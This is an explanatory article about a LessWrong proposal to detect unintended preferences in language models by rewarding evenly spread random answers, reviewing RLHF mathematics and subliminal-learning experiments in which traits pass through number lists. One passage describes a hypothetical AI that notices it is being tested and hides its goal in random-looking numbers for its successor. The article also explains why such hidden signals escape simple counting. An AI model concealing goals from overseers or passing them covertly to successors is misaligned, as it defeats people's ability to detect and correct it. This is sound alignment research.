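# Training language models to choose at random as a test for unintended preferences

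## What is the proposal?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, picks up habits from text and from human ratings of its answers. Some of these habits serve no purpose its developers intended. *Calibrating indifference*, an essay published on the web forum LessWrong on 9 September 2025, proposes detecting such habits and training them out by giving the model tasks on which people do not care which answer they get, and rewarding it for spreading its answers evenly. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want.

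One of the essay's examples is a request for a random integer from 0 to 99, with no outside tool. Every integer in the range is a correct answer, so a model with no reason to favour one should return each with probability 1/100. Over 10,000 separate calls, each integer should appear about 100 times, give or take about twenty by chance. A single reply of 42 is not informative, because an indifferent model also gives that answer one time in a hundred, but 8,000 such replies would be strong evidence that the model favours 42. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a rate close to this in a real model, which answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, compared with the 1% expected from an even spread. This is a distributional task, meaning that correct performance can be judged only from the spread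 of many answers.

### How a model picks a number

Language models handle text in chunks called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a model produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and a separate program draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Because the randomness comes from the sampling program, the model can answer the integer request well without generating any randomness itself, as long as it gives each allowed integer the same probability.

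The uniform distribution gives each of N valid answers a probability of 1/N. Total variation distance (TV) is a common measure of how far a model's distribution is from uniform. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the uniform ones.

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/N|

Suppose a model has to name red, green or blue at random, and its probabilities are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Each colour should have a probability of 1/3. The differences are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 2/3, and the score is half of that, or 1/3. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose numbers, Ansari (2026) interprets this score as the share of probability on the wrong answers. Here, red has an extra 1/3 of the total probability that should be split between green and blue. A perfectly even model scores 0. The worst possible score with N options is 1 − 1/N, which is 2/3 for a model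 that always answers red and 0.99 for a model that always gives the same one of a hundred integers.

The sampling program has a setting, the temperature, that changes the odds before the draw. At temperature 1 it uses the model's own probabilities. For an answer one token long, temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Equal odds over single tokens stay equal at any temperature above zero, but unequal odds change. The colour model's odds of 4 to 1 to 1 become 16 to 1 to 1 at temperature 0.5, where red comes up 89% of the time, and 2 to 1 to 1 at temperature 2, where red comes up half the time. The same model therefore has a TV of about 0.56 at temperature 0.5, 0.33 at temperature 1 and 0.17 at temperature 2. Because the temperature is not part of the model, Ansari treats the distribution at temperature 1, with no other filtering, as the model's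 own.

Two stages of training shape the odds. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In the second, developers use examples, human feedback or other rewards to train the base model to answer requests, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. The best-known method that uses human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. During this last step, a term called the KL penalty usually keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, the reference model, so that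 it does not learn to produce nonsense that scores highly.

### Tilts and goals

The claim that a model "prefers" 42 could mean that it returns 42 more often than it would by chance, which is a tilt in behaviour like that of a loaded die. It could also mean that the model, unlike any die, has 42 as a goal and would act to bring about 42s in other situations too, perhaps even giving up something else to do so.

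Much research on the preferences of language models explicitly studies tilts in their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them leave aside whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure. They gave twenty models pairs of tasks, made each model carry out the task it chose, and measured the strength of its preferences as the average distance of its choice probabilities from 50%, the point of indifference. The definition fits the integer request reasonably well. With a hundred integers instead of two tasks, indifference means choosing each integer 1% of the time, so distance from indifference becomes distance from the uniform distribution.

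People who work on AI safety worry about models' goals. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (February 2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues point out that the fear of misaligned AI presupposes that models have consistent preferences and that those preferences influence what the models do.

A model can meet the consistency condition without meeting the other. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven instruction-tuned models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies, or lives saved in one country or another. They built a ranking for each model from its choices, and the rankings predicted choices not used to build them with 94% accuracy on average, so the choices were consistent. The researchers then had the models translate and write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and told them that a sponsor would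 fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Some of these outcomes were high in the model's own ranking and others were low. Judges who could not see the promised outcome picked the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work. When the prompt simply urged them to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

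The experiment covers only how preferences influence writing quality, and they may show up elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman note that Slama and colleagues found models' donation advice and refusals to be consistent with their measured preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences may also be unstable across situations. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds, from more than 1.2 million paired choices by five models, that the setting a model works in substantially changes how it ranks countries. However, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of two models that tracks which tasks they favour and helps control the choice. Some of that information carries over when the model plays a different character. These results indicate more than a habit of wording, but they are far from showing that the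 models have a plan.

A leftover preference is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour to favour some outcome, which training produced and no one intended. The tendency need not involve a goal. However, the proposal depends on a link between such tendencies and goals, because it treats uneven answers to trivial requests as a possible sign of a liking that could guide the model's behaviour when the stakes are high.

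### The argument

*Calibrating indifference* borrows a frame from classical test theory, the branch of psychology that treats a test score as a true value plus error. On this view, an AI system's behaviour varies partly for reasons that idealised humans would endorse. The rest of the variation is either systematic error, such as flattering the user, or noise, which consists of features that happened to coincide with good ratings or that nobody cared to remove. The proposal addresses only the noise.

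1. People who rate answers miss some of the patterns in them, and a rater who must choose between two answers that look equally good may reward a pattern by accident.
2. Training may reinforce the pattern. No company pays people to rate every kind of output, so many quirks never meet a rating that would push against them.
3. A hidden liking can affect behaviour far removed from its object. The essay's evidence is an experiment in which a model with a liking for owls passed the liking on through sequences of numbers.
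4. The inference may also run the other way. If a model behaves randomly in all areas where indifference is the right response, that could indicate that no such liking formed in training, and that the model's highest preference is to carry out the exact task it has received.
5. A reward for even choice should therefore push out a hidden liking that makes the choices uneven.

The proposal depends most on the fourth step, which requires every hidden preference to affect the answers, but the owl experiment covers only some preferences.

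The author grants that newer methods, which let raters declare a tie or give more weight to confident ratings, add few random preferences. But these methods don't remove existing patterns. The author argues that a pattern that makes no difference to an answer's usefulness still has a 50% chance of being rewarded. Even so, the author thinks the problem "does not seem very concerning" in practice, because intended preferences should correlate with reward far more strongly than accidental ones and gradually overpower them.

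The author has two reasons for not leaving it there. The first is that removing an unintended preference might damage an intended one. An earlier LessWrong essay, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, recounts an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano about a model at OpenAI that its developers had accidentally trained too hard towards positive sentiment. However a story began, the model steered it to a wedding party. To stop this, developers might weaken the model's pull towards positive sentiment, including the part they wanted. The author calls this an incentive for "making models a little evil".

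The other consideration is a thought experiment. An advanced AI loves owls so much that it would sacrifice a billion people to save one, but nobody ever asks it a question that would reveal this. It realizes it is being tested, fears that its successor will not share its love of owls, and hides that love in random-looking numbers from which the successor will learn. Human raters would see only numbers and have no reason to object. This AI has a goal in the full sense and plans around it. The author supposes, for the sake of argument, that developers can already get honest answers from their models, perhaps with a lie detector, and presents the owl case as a complication that would remain.

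### Two versions of the training

The first version uses distributional tasks directly. A trainer asks for a random integer, or for a list of words in random order, collects many answers to the same request and rewards the model when the answers are close to uniformly distributed. Five words have 120 possible orders, so each should appear with probability 1/120. The essay rules out tools for the integer task. A model that can run code could call a random number generator and return even results while its own probabilities stayed as uneven as before.

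The second version, tie-equalisation, applies to ordinary answers. Whenever the ratings suggest that two answers are equally good, training teaches the model to give each "with 50 % probability". For anything longer than a few words, this must mean half of the pair's combined probability, because the model could also write countless other answers. If answer A has a probability of 0.008 and answer B 0.002, A's share is 80 %, and tie-equalisation would reduce it to 50 %.

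The essay insists that this differs from the KL penalty, and the mathematics bears it out. In the standard form of RLHF the ideal end point gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the score from the reward model and β sets the strength of the penalty. When A and B have equal scores, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels in the ratio. A model that started out favouring A by four to one would end up favouring A by four to one. The penalty thus preserves whatever tilt the reference model had among equally good answers, while tie-equalisation acts on that tilt directly.

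The versions also differ in what a trainer must know beforehand. With the integers, the trainer can tell from the request which answers are correct. With ties, people have to judge which answers are equally good, and two essays that raters score the same may still differ in ways that matter to someone.

### A test or a training target

The same tasks can be used to measure a model or to change it, and the essay describes both uses within a few lines of each other. To test a model without changing it, an examiner collects its answers, computes how far their distribution is from uniform, and treats a large distance as a reason to investigate further. This test is useful only if hidden preferences bias the answers more than harmless causes do.

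When evenness is the training target, the model is rewarded for choosing evenly among the options. The hope is that the model will become even by losing the preference that skewed its answers. But it might learn only to give even odds when someone asks for a random integer, with nothing else changed. An even spread of integers after such training shows that the training worked on integers, but it is little evidence of any deeper change. Anyone who wanted to use evenness for both training and testing would have to keep some tasks out of the training, for instance by rewarding evenness on integers and later testing on word order.

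Under "epistemic status", a heading writers on LessWrong use to state how sure they are, the author expresses high uncertainty, claims to be "a total beginner" and says the review of existing literature relied on GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The essay reports no experiments. It also doesn't specify how many answers a trainer should compare, what formula would turn their spread into a reward, or how close to uniform the distribution of answers must be.

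## How could training leave preferences that no one intended?

The LessWrong proposal attributes unintended preferences mostly to raters having to choose between answers they find equally good. The harm from these forced choices depends on how developers turn them into scores.

### From forced choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write it in terms of each answer's score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

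P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability that A wins depends only on A's score minus B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is 1 higher. The difference in scores equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to B's. Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

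Suppose 100 raters compare two equally good answers, A and B, and each picks one at random. The split will be 55 to 45 or more uneven about 37% of the time. If 55 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is log(55/45), or about 0.20, although the true gap is zero.

The next stage of RLHF can turn this small error into a large one. In the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty, the ratio between the two answers is

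π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

where π_ref is again the reference model's probability and β the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that started with even odds would end up giving A 88% of the pair's combined probability. With a stronger penalty the damage is small: at a β of 1, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

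This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the noise exactly. A real reward model is a neural network that scores every answer with the same parameters, so it can't set each answer's score independently and may smooth out much of the noise. This smoothing helps when a pair has only one rating, because fitting a single choice exactly would require an infinite gap between the two answers' scores.

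Some evidence suggests that gaps of this size do occur. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) quotes the scores of ten reward models that another team trained on a public set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In one pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average gap across the ten models was 0.0027, but the standard deviation was 0.22. A developer who used just one of these models could easily get a gap of 0.2 in either direction, with nothing in the answers to justify it. However, the spread reflects differences between reward models, not a 55-to-45 split among raters.

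### Do accidental rewards cancel?

According to the LessWrong post, a pattern that doesn't affect an answer's usefulness, such as an essay being about owls, has a 50% chance of being rewarded. This is correct for a single forced choice between two answers if only one contains the pattern. But the pattern is equally likely to be penalised, so over many independent ratings the rewards and penalties should largely cancel out.

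Chance typically leaves a gap of about 2/√n after n random choices, which is 0.2 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds by 1.2. After a million choices, the factor falls to 1.02. The choices can be between different pairs of essays. If the reward model has learned to treat the presence of owls as a feature, every tie in which only one essay mentions owls helps to correct its estimate.

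Cancellation works less well for rare patterns, and there may be many of those. If 1,000 irrelevant patterns each appeared in 100 ties, chance would split the ratings 60 to 40 or more unevenly for about 57 of them, and no one could predict which. At a β of 0.1, a 60 to 40 split multiplies the odds by 58.

Cancellation also fails when raters make the same mistake. If most of them break ties by picking the longer answer, more ratings will only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher. The 50% figure therefore overstates the danger from common patterns that raters ignore, and it doesn't account for shared habits, which could do more damage than chance.

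### Letting raters declare a tie

The LessWrong author's first remedy is a rating scale with a midpoint, so that raters can call two answers equal. Many developers throw such ties away. Chen and colleagues cite Meta, which discarded pairs of similar answers when developing its Llama 3 models.

Discarding ties removes the coin flips from the data, but it doesn't teach the model to be indifferent. Chen and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. Training widens the margin, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

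The researchers had a translation model produce 32 translations of each sentence and ranked them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. They trained one model only on clear pairs, then measured its margins on tied pairs from new sentences. At a β of 0.1, the margins averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 5 implies 99% confidence that a rater would prefer one answer, so the model had strong preferences between tied translations that nothing in its training data justified.

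This is the most direct evidence here that preference training can make a model favor one option when the intended ranking has them tied. However, an automatic measure defined the ties, and human readers might have had good reasons to prefer one of the translations.

A better use of ties is to include them in the formula. The version by Rao and Kupper (1967), known as Bradley-Terry with ties, adds a number θ of at least 1 that controls how often raters declare a tie:

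P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ·exp(r_B))

The probability that B beats A has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. For equally good answers and θ = 3, A wins 25% of the time, B wins 25% and raters declare a tie the other 50%. A tie now counts as evidence that the two scores are close.

Liu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model with ties to work out the effect of forced choices when data are unlimited. They assume that raters break ties at random, so each tie adds half a vote to each side. Equally good answers then receive equal scores, but forced choices understate real preferences. For example, suppose raters prefer A 50% of the time, prefer B 20% and call it a tie 30%. The model with ties gives a gap of 0.69 between the scores of A and B. If the raters must choose, A wins 65% of the comparisons and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of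 0.62. Forced choices therefore weaken the preferences that developers want. Accidental preferences between equally good answers come instead from having too few ratings.

The tie-aware methods shrink accidental gaps in practice. When Chen and colleagues added tied pairs and built the Rao-Kupper formula into DPO, the standard deviation of the margins on new tied pairs fell from 13.2 to 1.3. The models did about as well at translation and summarisation as those trained on clear pairs alone. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, also reports that ordinary Bradley-Terry often gives tied pairs sizeable gaps and that the version with ties keeps those gaps near zero. There is less evidence from ties labelled by humans. Liu and colleagues got better results with ties than without, but they used language models to label the ties because datasets with human tie labels were scarce.

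Two answers are tied in DPO when the margin between them is zero, which means that training has multiplied both probabilities by the same factor. The probabilities themselves can still differ. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.008 and B a probability of 0.002. If training raises these to 0.012 and 0.003, each answer is 1.5 times as likely as before, so the margin is zero, but the model still favours A by four to one. Tie-equalisation would instead give each answer a probability of 0.0075.

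The LessWrong author also mentions methods that give more weight to confident ratings, or to ratings on which raters agree. Liu and colleagues describe related variants of DPO. One requires the gap between the preferred and rejected answers to exceed a set amount, which developers can increase for stronger preferences. Another corrects on average for noise in the labels.

Giving unsure votes less weight does not by itself shrink the score gap learned from a tie. If all 100 raters in the earlier example were unsure and each vote counted a tenth as much, the best-fitting gap would still be log(55/45), because scaling every vote equally doesn't change the best fit. The lower weight matters only when something else also affects the scores, such as confident ratings of similar answers or a penalty on large gaps.

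### Tilts that training inherits

Even perfect ratings would leave some unintended preferences in place, because the KL penalty preserves the ratio of the probabilities that the reference model gives to equally good answers. Any habit that the reference model picked up from its training text can therefore survive.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies this for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one example, a base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers share the rest. As β approaches zero, the ideal distribution drops the wrong answers and rescales the correct ones to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The second answer remains 2.2 times as likely as the first, although both earn the same reward.

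Some training methods strengthen preferences the model already has. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) examines a method in which a copy of the model is shown a correct answer and then grades the model's own attempts word by word. Correct answers of a common type are more likely to serve as the example, and the copy gives higher grades to attempts that resemble it. The researchers show that if the examples give more support to the likelier of two correct answers, the method's theoretical optimum widens the gap between their probabilities. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded regions, the method settled on whichever region the starting model slightly favoured, however strong the KL penalty was, while ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty covered both.

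A model may also be unable to reach the ideal end point. Dymetman built a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't represent the ideal spread over the nine correct sequences. At a β of 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on a single correct sequence. Dymetman argues that a weak penalty generally pushes a restricted model towards this kind of concentration, since memorising one correct answer is easier than spreading probability over many, but he calls this a qualitative prediction and not a guarantee. The problem should matter little for a random integer that fits in a single token, but it could matter more for word order, where each word has to depend on all the earlier ones.

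### Drift without a penalty

Some developers leave out the KL penalty when a program can check whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics. Training then maximizes only the expected reward, which is the average reward over the answers the model would give. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that a model earns the maximum whenever all its answers are correct, no matter how often it gives each one. A model that always gives the same correct answer therefore scores as well as one that gives every correct answer equally often.

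Although the objective is indifferent between these distributions, the training process may not be. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference, divided by the spread of the rewards, is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Lochab and colleagues show that if correct answer 1 starts out likelier than correct answer 2, the logarithm of the ratio between them grows on average at each step by

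η · A⁺ · K · (π(1) − π(2))

Here η is the step size, A⁺ is the advantage that correct answers share, and K is the number of answers in the group. The more likely answer appears in more samples, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes even more likely. An answer that has become rare may never recover, because training can't reinforce an answer that it never samples. With K at 8, an answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

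Training can leave a preference even when the model starts with none. In a simulation with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues started the model from a uniform distribution, and it still collapsed onto one of them. Small groups rarely contain each answer equally often, and GRPO amplified whichever answer happened to appear more often. The result fits the definition of a leftover preference well, because nobody rated the answers, the starting model favoured none of them, and the one it collapsed onto was arbitrary.

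Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar result without any sampling noise. They treat training as a smooth climb towards higher expected reward and let each outcome have its own adjustable score. The logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives correct answers A and B with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The rate is 0.16 − 0.08, or 0.08, and A pulls away from B although they earn the same reward.

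If every possible answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities do not change. Sinha and colleagues' formula therefore does not support, in every case, their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. The drift needs either some worse answers or noise in the sampling. It also slows as the model improves. In the example, once the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.04, with A at 0.64 and B at 0.32, the rate is only about 0.013.

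If a model asked for a random integer always returns a whole number from 0 to 99, every answer is correct, and GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is correct. A reward for valid integers would therefore strengthen an existing preference for 42 only while the model still made mistakes, and would leave it unchanged after that. On harder tasks, wrong answers remain common for longer, so the drift can continue for longer. Both proofs also assume that each answer, or group of similar answers, has its own adjustable score, whereas in a real model a change to one answer affects many others.

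### The wedding party

According to the LessWrong author, the OpenAI model produced wedding parties because weddings coincided so closely with niceness in training that the model could not distinguish the two. The source is a secondhand account in *Mysteries of mode collapse* of an anecdote from Paul Christiano, not a measured result.

In that account, too much training towards positive sentiment is enough to explain the weddings, without any coincidence. Weddings are among the happier things a story can describe, so a model trained hard enough to be positive could end up writing about them even if every score was accurate. Suppose the reward model scored wedding stories 0.5 higher than other cheerful stories. At a β of 0.1 this would multiply the odds of a wedding by about 150, and at a β of 0.05 by about 22,000.

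The wedding party is still a leftover preference, because nobody wanted every story to end that way. But it came from a real difference in reward and too much optimisation, not from raters choosing at random between equal answers. Tie labels would probably not have prevented it, since a wedding scores higher than an ordinary afternoon for positive sentiment.

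## Can a hidden preference affect apparently random output?

The LessWrong proposal can work only if a model's preference for one thing changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks, such as choosing random integers. *Calibrating indifference* relies on the owl experiment as evidence that this happens.

### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described the experiment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They found that a trait can pass between models through training data that looks unrelated to it, and they called this subliminal learning. The teacher is the model that has the trait and writes the data, and the student is the model that trains on the data.

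1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's request, stating that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. The requests never mention owls.
3. They filter out every answer that is not a properly formatted list of numbers.
4. They train the student on the remaining lists. It starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher and never sees the system prompt about owls.
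5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, a Spanish news agency report from April 2026. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone does not explain the difference. The researchers saw similar increases with other animals and with trees.

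The trait passed mainly when teacher and student came from the same underlying model, in this case GPT-4.1. The student also had to be trained on the teacher's answers, and DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, a Turkish press account, reports that merely showing them to a model had no such effect. A shared model may not always be necessary, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's requests covered a broad range of subjects.

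The owl-loving AI in the LessWrong thought experiment hides its love in numbers on purpose. The subliminal learning experiment gives no evidence that its teacher planned this. But the system prompts that later researchers copied from it instruct the teacher to fill its answers with love for the animal, so the teacher may have only been following instructions. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a teacher without such an instruction. They trained it on 400 questions and answers that expressed a liking for cats, then trained a student on its numbers. The student named cats 19.2% of the time, less often than students of a teacher with a system prompt. This teacher is closer to a model with a leftover preference because its liking for cats came from training, although the researchers put it there deliberately.

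It is also debatable whether the student acquires a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that because these experiments use teachers that favour the animal, they can't distinguish a student that likes owls from one in which owls come up more easily. Blank and colleagues mention that a student with the cat trait never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which is some evidence of a real preference. The trait also doesn't always transfer exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often acquire something similar to the teacher's trait.

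### Does it happen in other models?

OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-4.1 training service that the original study used. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment on models whose parameters anyone can download. It used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, and added Ministral 8B. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, and the researchers kept 10,000 for training. They then asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and compared its answers with a control student's.

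The effect reappeared for some preferences and models but not others. Students of Qwen teachers that preferred eagles, pandas or phoenixes became more likely than the control to name that animal, while students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The Qwen control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher preferred Trump. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral almost none.

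The researchers also replaced the numbers with chess moves, which transmitted the traits less well. Restricting the Qwen teachers to shorter numbers made the effect stronger, and it was usually strongest with single digits. The researchers had expected a weaker effect because they thought shorter numbers would leave less room for a hidden signal. This result is encouraging for the LessWrong proposal because it means a preference can affect choices from a set small enough to count easily.

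Besides changing Qwen's favourite animal, training on the lists reduced the share of its answers that named a single animal as requested from about 99% to about 50%. Many of the other answers expressed the trait in some other form. A change this disruptive is a poor model of the slight preferences that ordinary training might leave.

### How can numbers carry a liking?

Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect to a steering vector. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour, for instance towards talking about cats.

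To find the teacher's vector, they ran the same requests with a cat-loving system prompt and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference:

v_teacher = average over requests x of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h stands for the model's activations. The student's vector is similarly the average change in activations produced by training on the numbers. As training went on, the student's vector pointed more and more in the same direction as the teacher's. A control student's vector stayed almost unrelated to the teacher's.

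The researchers then tested whether the vector causes the effect. When they removed it from the teacher but kept the system prompt, the teacher's numbers no longer passed on the preference for the animal. When they dropped the system prompt and added only the vector, the numbers did pass it on. Removing a trained student's own vector eliminated more than half of its preference. The rest is unexplained, and Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector accounts for the whole effect.

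On this account, adding the vector makes the model more likely to mention cats, which anyone could recognise, and also slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens in ways specific to that model. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves these small changes. A student built from the same model can reproduce them by learning the vector, and it acquires the liking for cats as well. A different model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't move it towards a liking for cats. In one test, steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers generated by a Qwen teacher with that trait.

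This also helps explain why some preferences fail to transfer to a student. Of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that never made the model name them, and no student learned to prefer those four either.

Students also learned random vectors, which had no recognisable meaning and produced no visible trait. A change inside a model can therefore affect its numbers without being a preference. A trait may also have changed the teacher's output even if the student didn't learn it.

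Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of this addition. The liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the liking for eagles at rank 64, and both effects weakened at much higher ranks. When the researchers trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

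These results suggest that students absorb traits only under some conditions. They are weaker evidence on whether a trait alters the teacher's numbers, because the teacher writes the same lists regardless of how the student is later trained. They also don't establish what happened with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not disclosed how its service trained the models.

### Likings that pass through ratings

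*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a biased rater can pass on a preference without writing any of the training data.

The researchers had a neutral student write five lists of numbers for each request. They used a second copy of the same model as the judge and calculated the probability it assigned to each list under an animal-loving system prompt and under a neutral one. The list whose probability rose most under the animal-loving prompt became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected answer. The researchers trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another with the labels swapped.

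If the labels carried no trace of the judge's preference, each student should have favored the judge's animal more than the other student did about half the time. When the judge preferred lions, the student trained on the original labels gave the lion a higher probability than the other student did on 96% of the test questions. The figure was 82% for cats but only 52% for pandas. The result also depended on access to the judge's probabilities. When the judge had to state its choice in words, as AI judges normally do, the figures fell to 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the student with the original labels tended to favor the animal less than the other student did. A judge that had itself been through subliminal learning did better on lions and pandas but still failed on cats.

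A person would call almost any two of these lists a tie, and discarding ties would remove those labels from training. A judge that compares exact probabilities would hardly ever record a tie.

### Could someone see it by counting?

The owl experiment is evidence that a model's preference can alter the numbers it generates and that a student can absorb the preference from them. The teacher and control started from the same model, so their numbers must have differed in some way for their students to turn out differently. But a person might not be able to detect that difference by counting how often each number appears.

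van der Weijden and colleagues looked at the counts for a panda-loving Qwen teacher. The numbers were far from uniform, with peaks at runs of consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. But the control teacher had the same peaks. An examiner who measured only the distance from uniform would have found plenty of unevenness in both, and almost none of it came from pandas.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists by teachers with the trait from control lists. It scored 0.53, meaning it would rank a list from a teacher with the trait above a control list 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the panda teacher's lists were enough to pass its liking for pandas on to a student.

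A score of 0.53 does not quite support their conclusion that the two sets of lists are not meaningfully separable. In a test on 10,000 lists of each kind, chance would typically move the score by only about 0.004, so 0.53 would reflect a real difference, too small to see in one list but clear across thousands. A better classifier might find a larger difference. The result covers only one method on one model's lists, so some other count might still reveal a trait.

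*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns as invisible to human inspection and argues that researchers must use the model itself to find them. It also cites evidence that a small fraction of the tokens carries most of the signal. Counting all the numbers together would dilute that signal.

Counting all the answers together can also hide a strong pattern completely. Suppose a model has to name a random number from 1 to 4, and it always picks an odd number after a formal request and an even one after a casual request. If half the requests are formal and half are casual, odd and even numbers will come up equally often overall.

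| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | TV from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Casual | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| All requests together | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The total is perfectly even, although the wording of the request determines half of what there is to know about the answer. In general, an even total requires only that

Σ w_c · p(y | c) = 1/N for every answer y

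where w_c is the share of requests of kind c and p(y | c) is the probability of y after such a request. Many uneven distributions average out in this way. The balance depends on the mix of requests: if 80% were formal, each odd number would come up 40% of the time and each even number 10%, and the TV would rise to 0.3.

Repeating the same request would expose this model immediately, but only for that wording. Lists of numbers make the problem harder because each number in a list follows different earlier numbers. Nief and colleagues count about 640,000 possible requests in their version of the experiment and used 10,000 of them for each set of lists. A table of how often each number appears therefore combines thousands of contexts that almost never recur.

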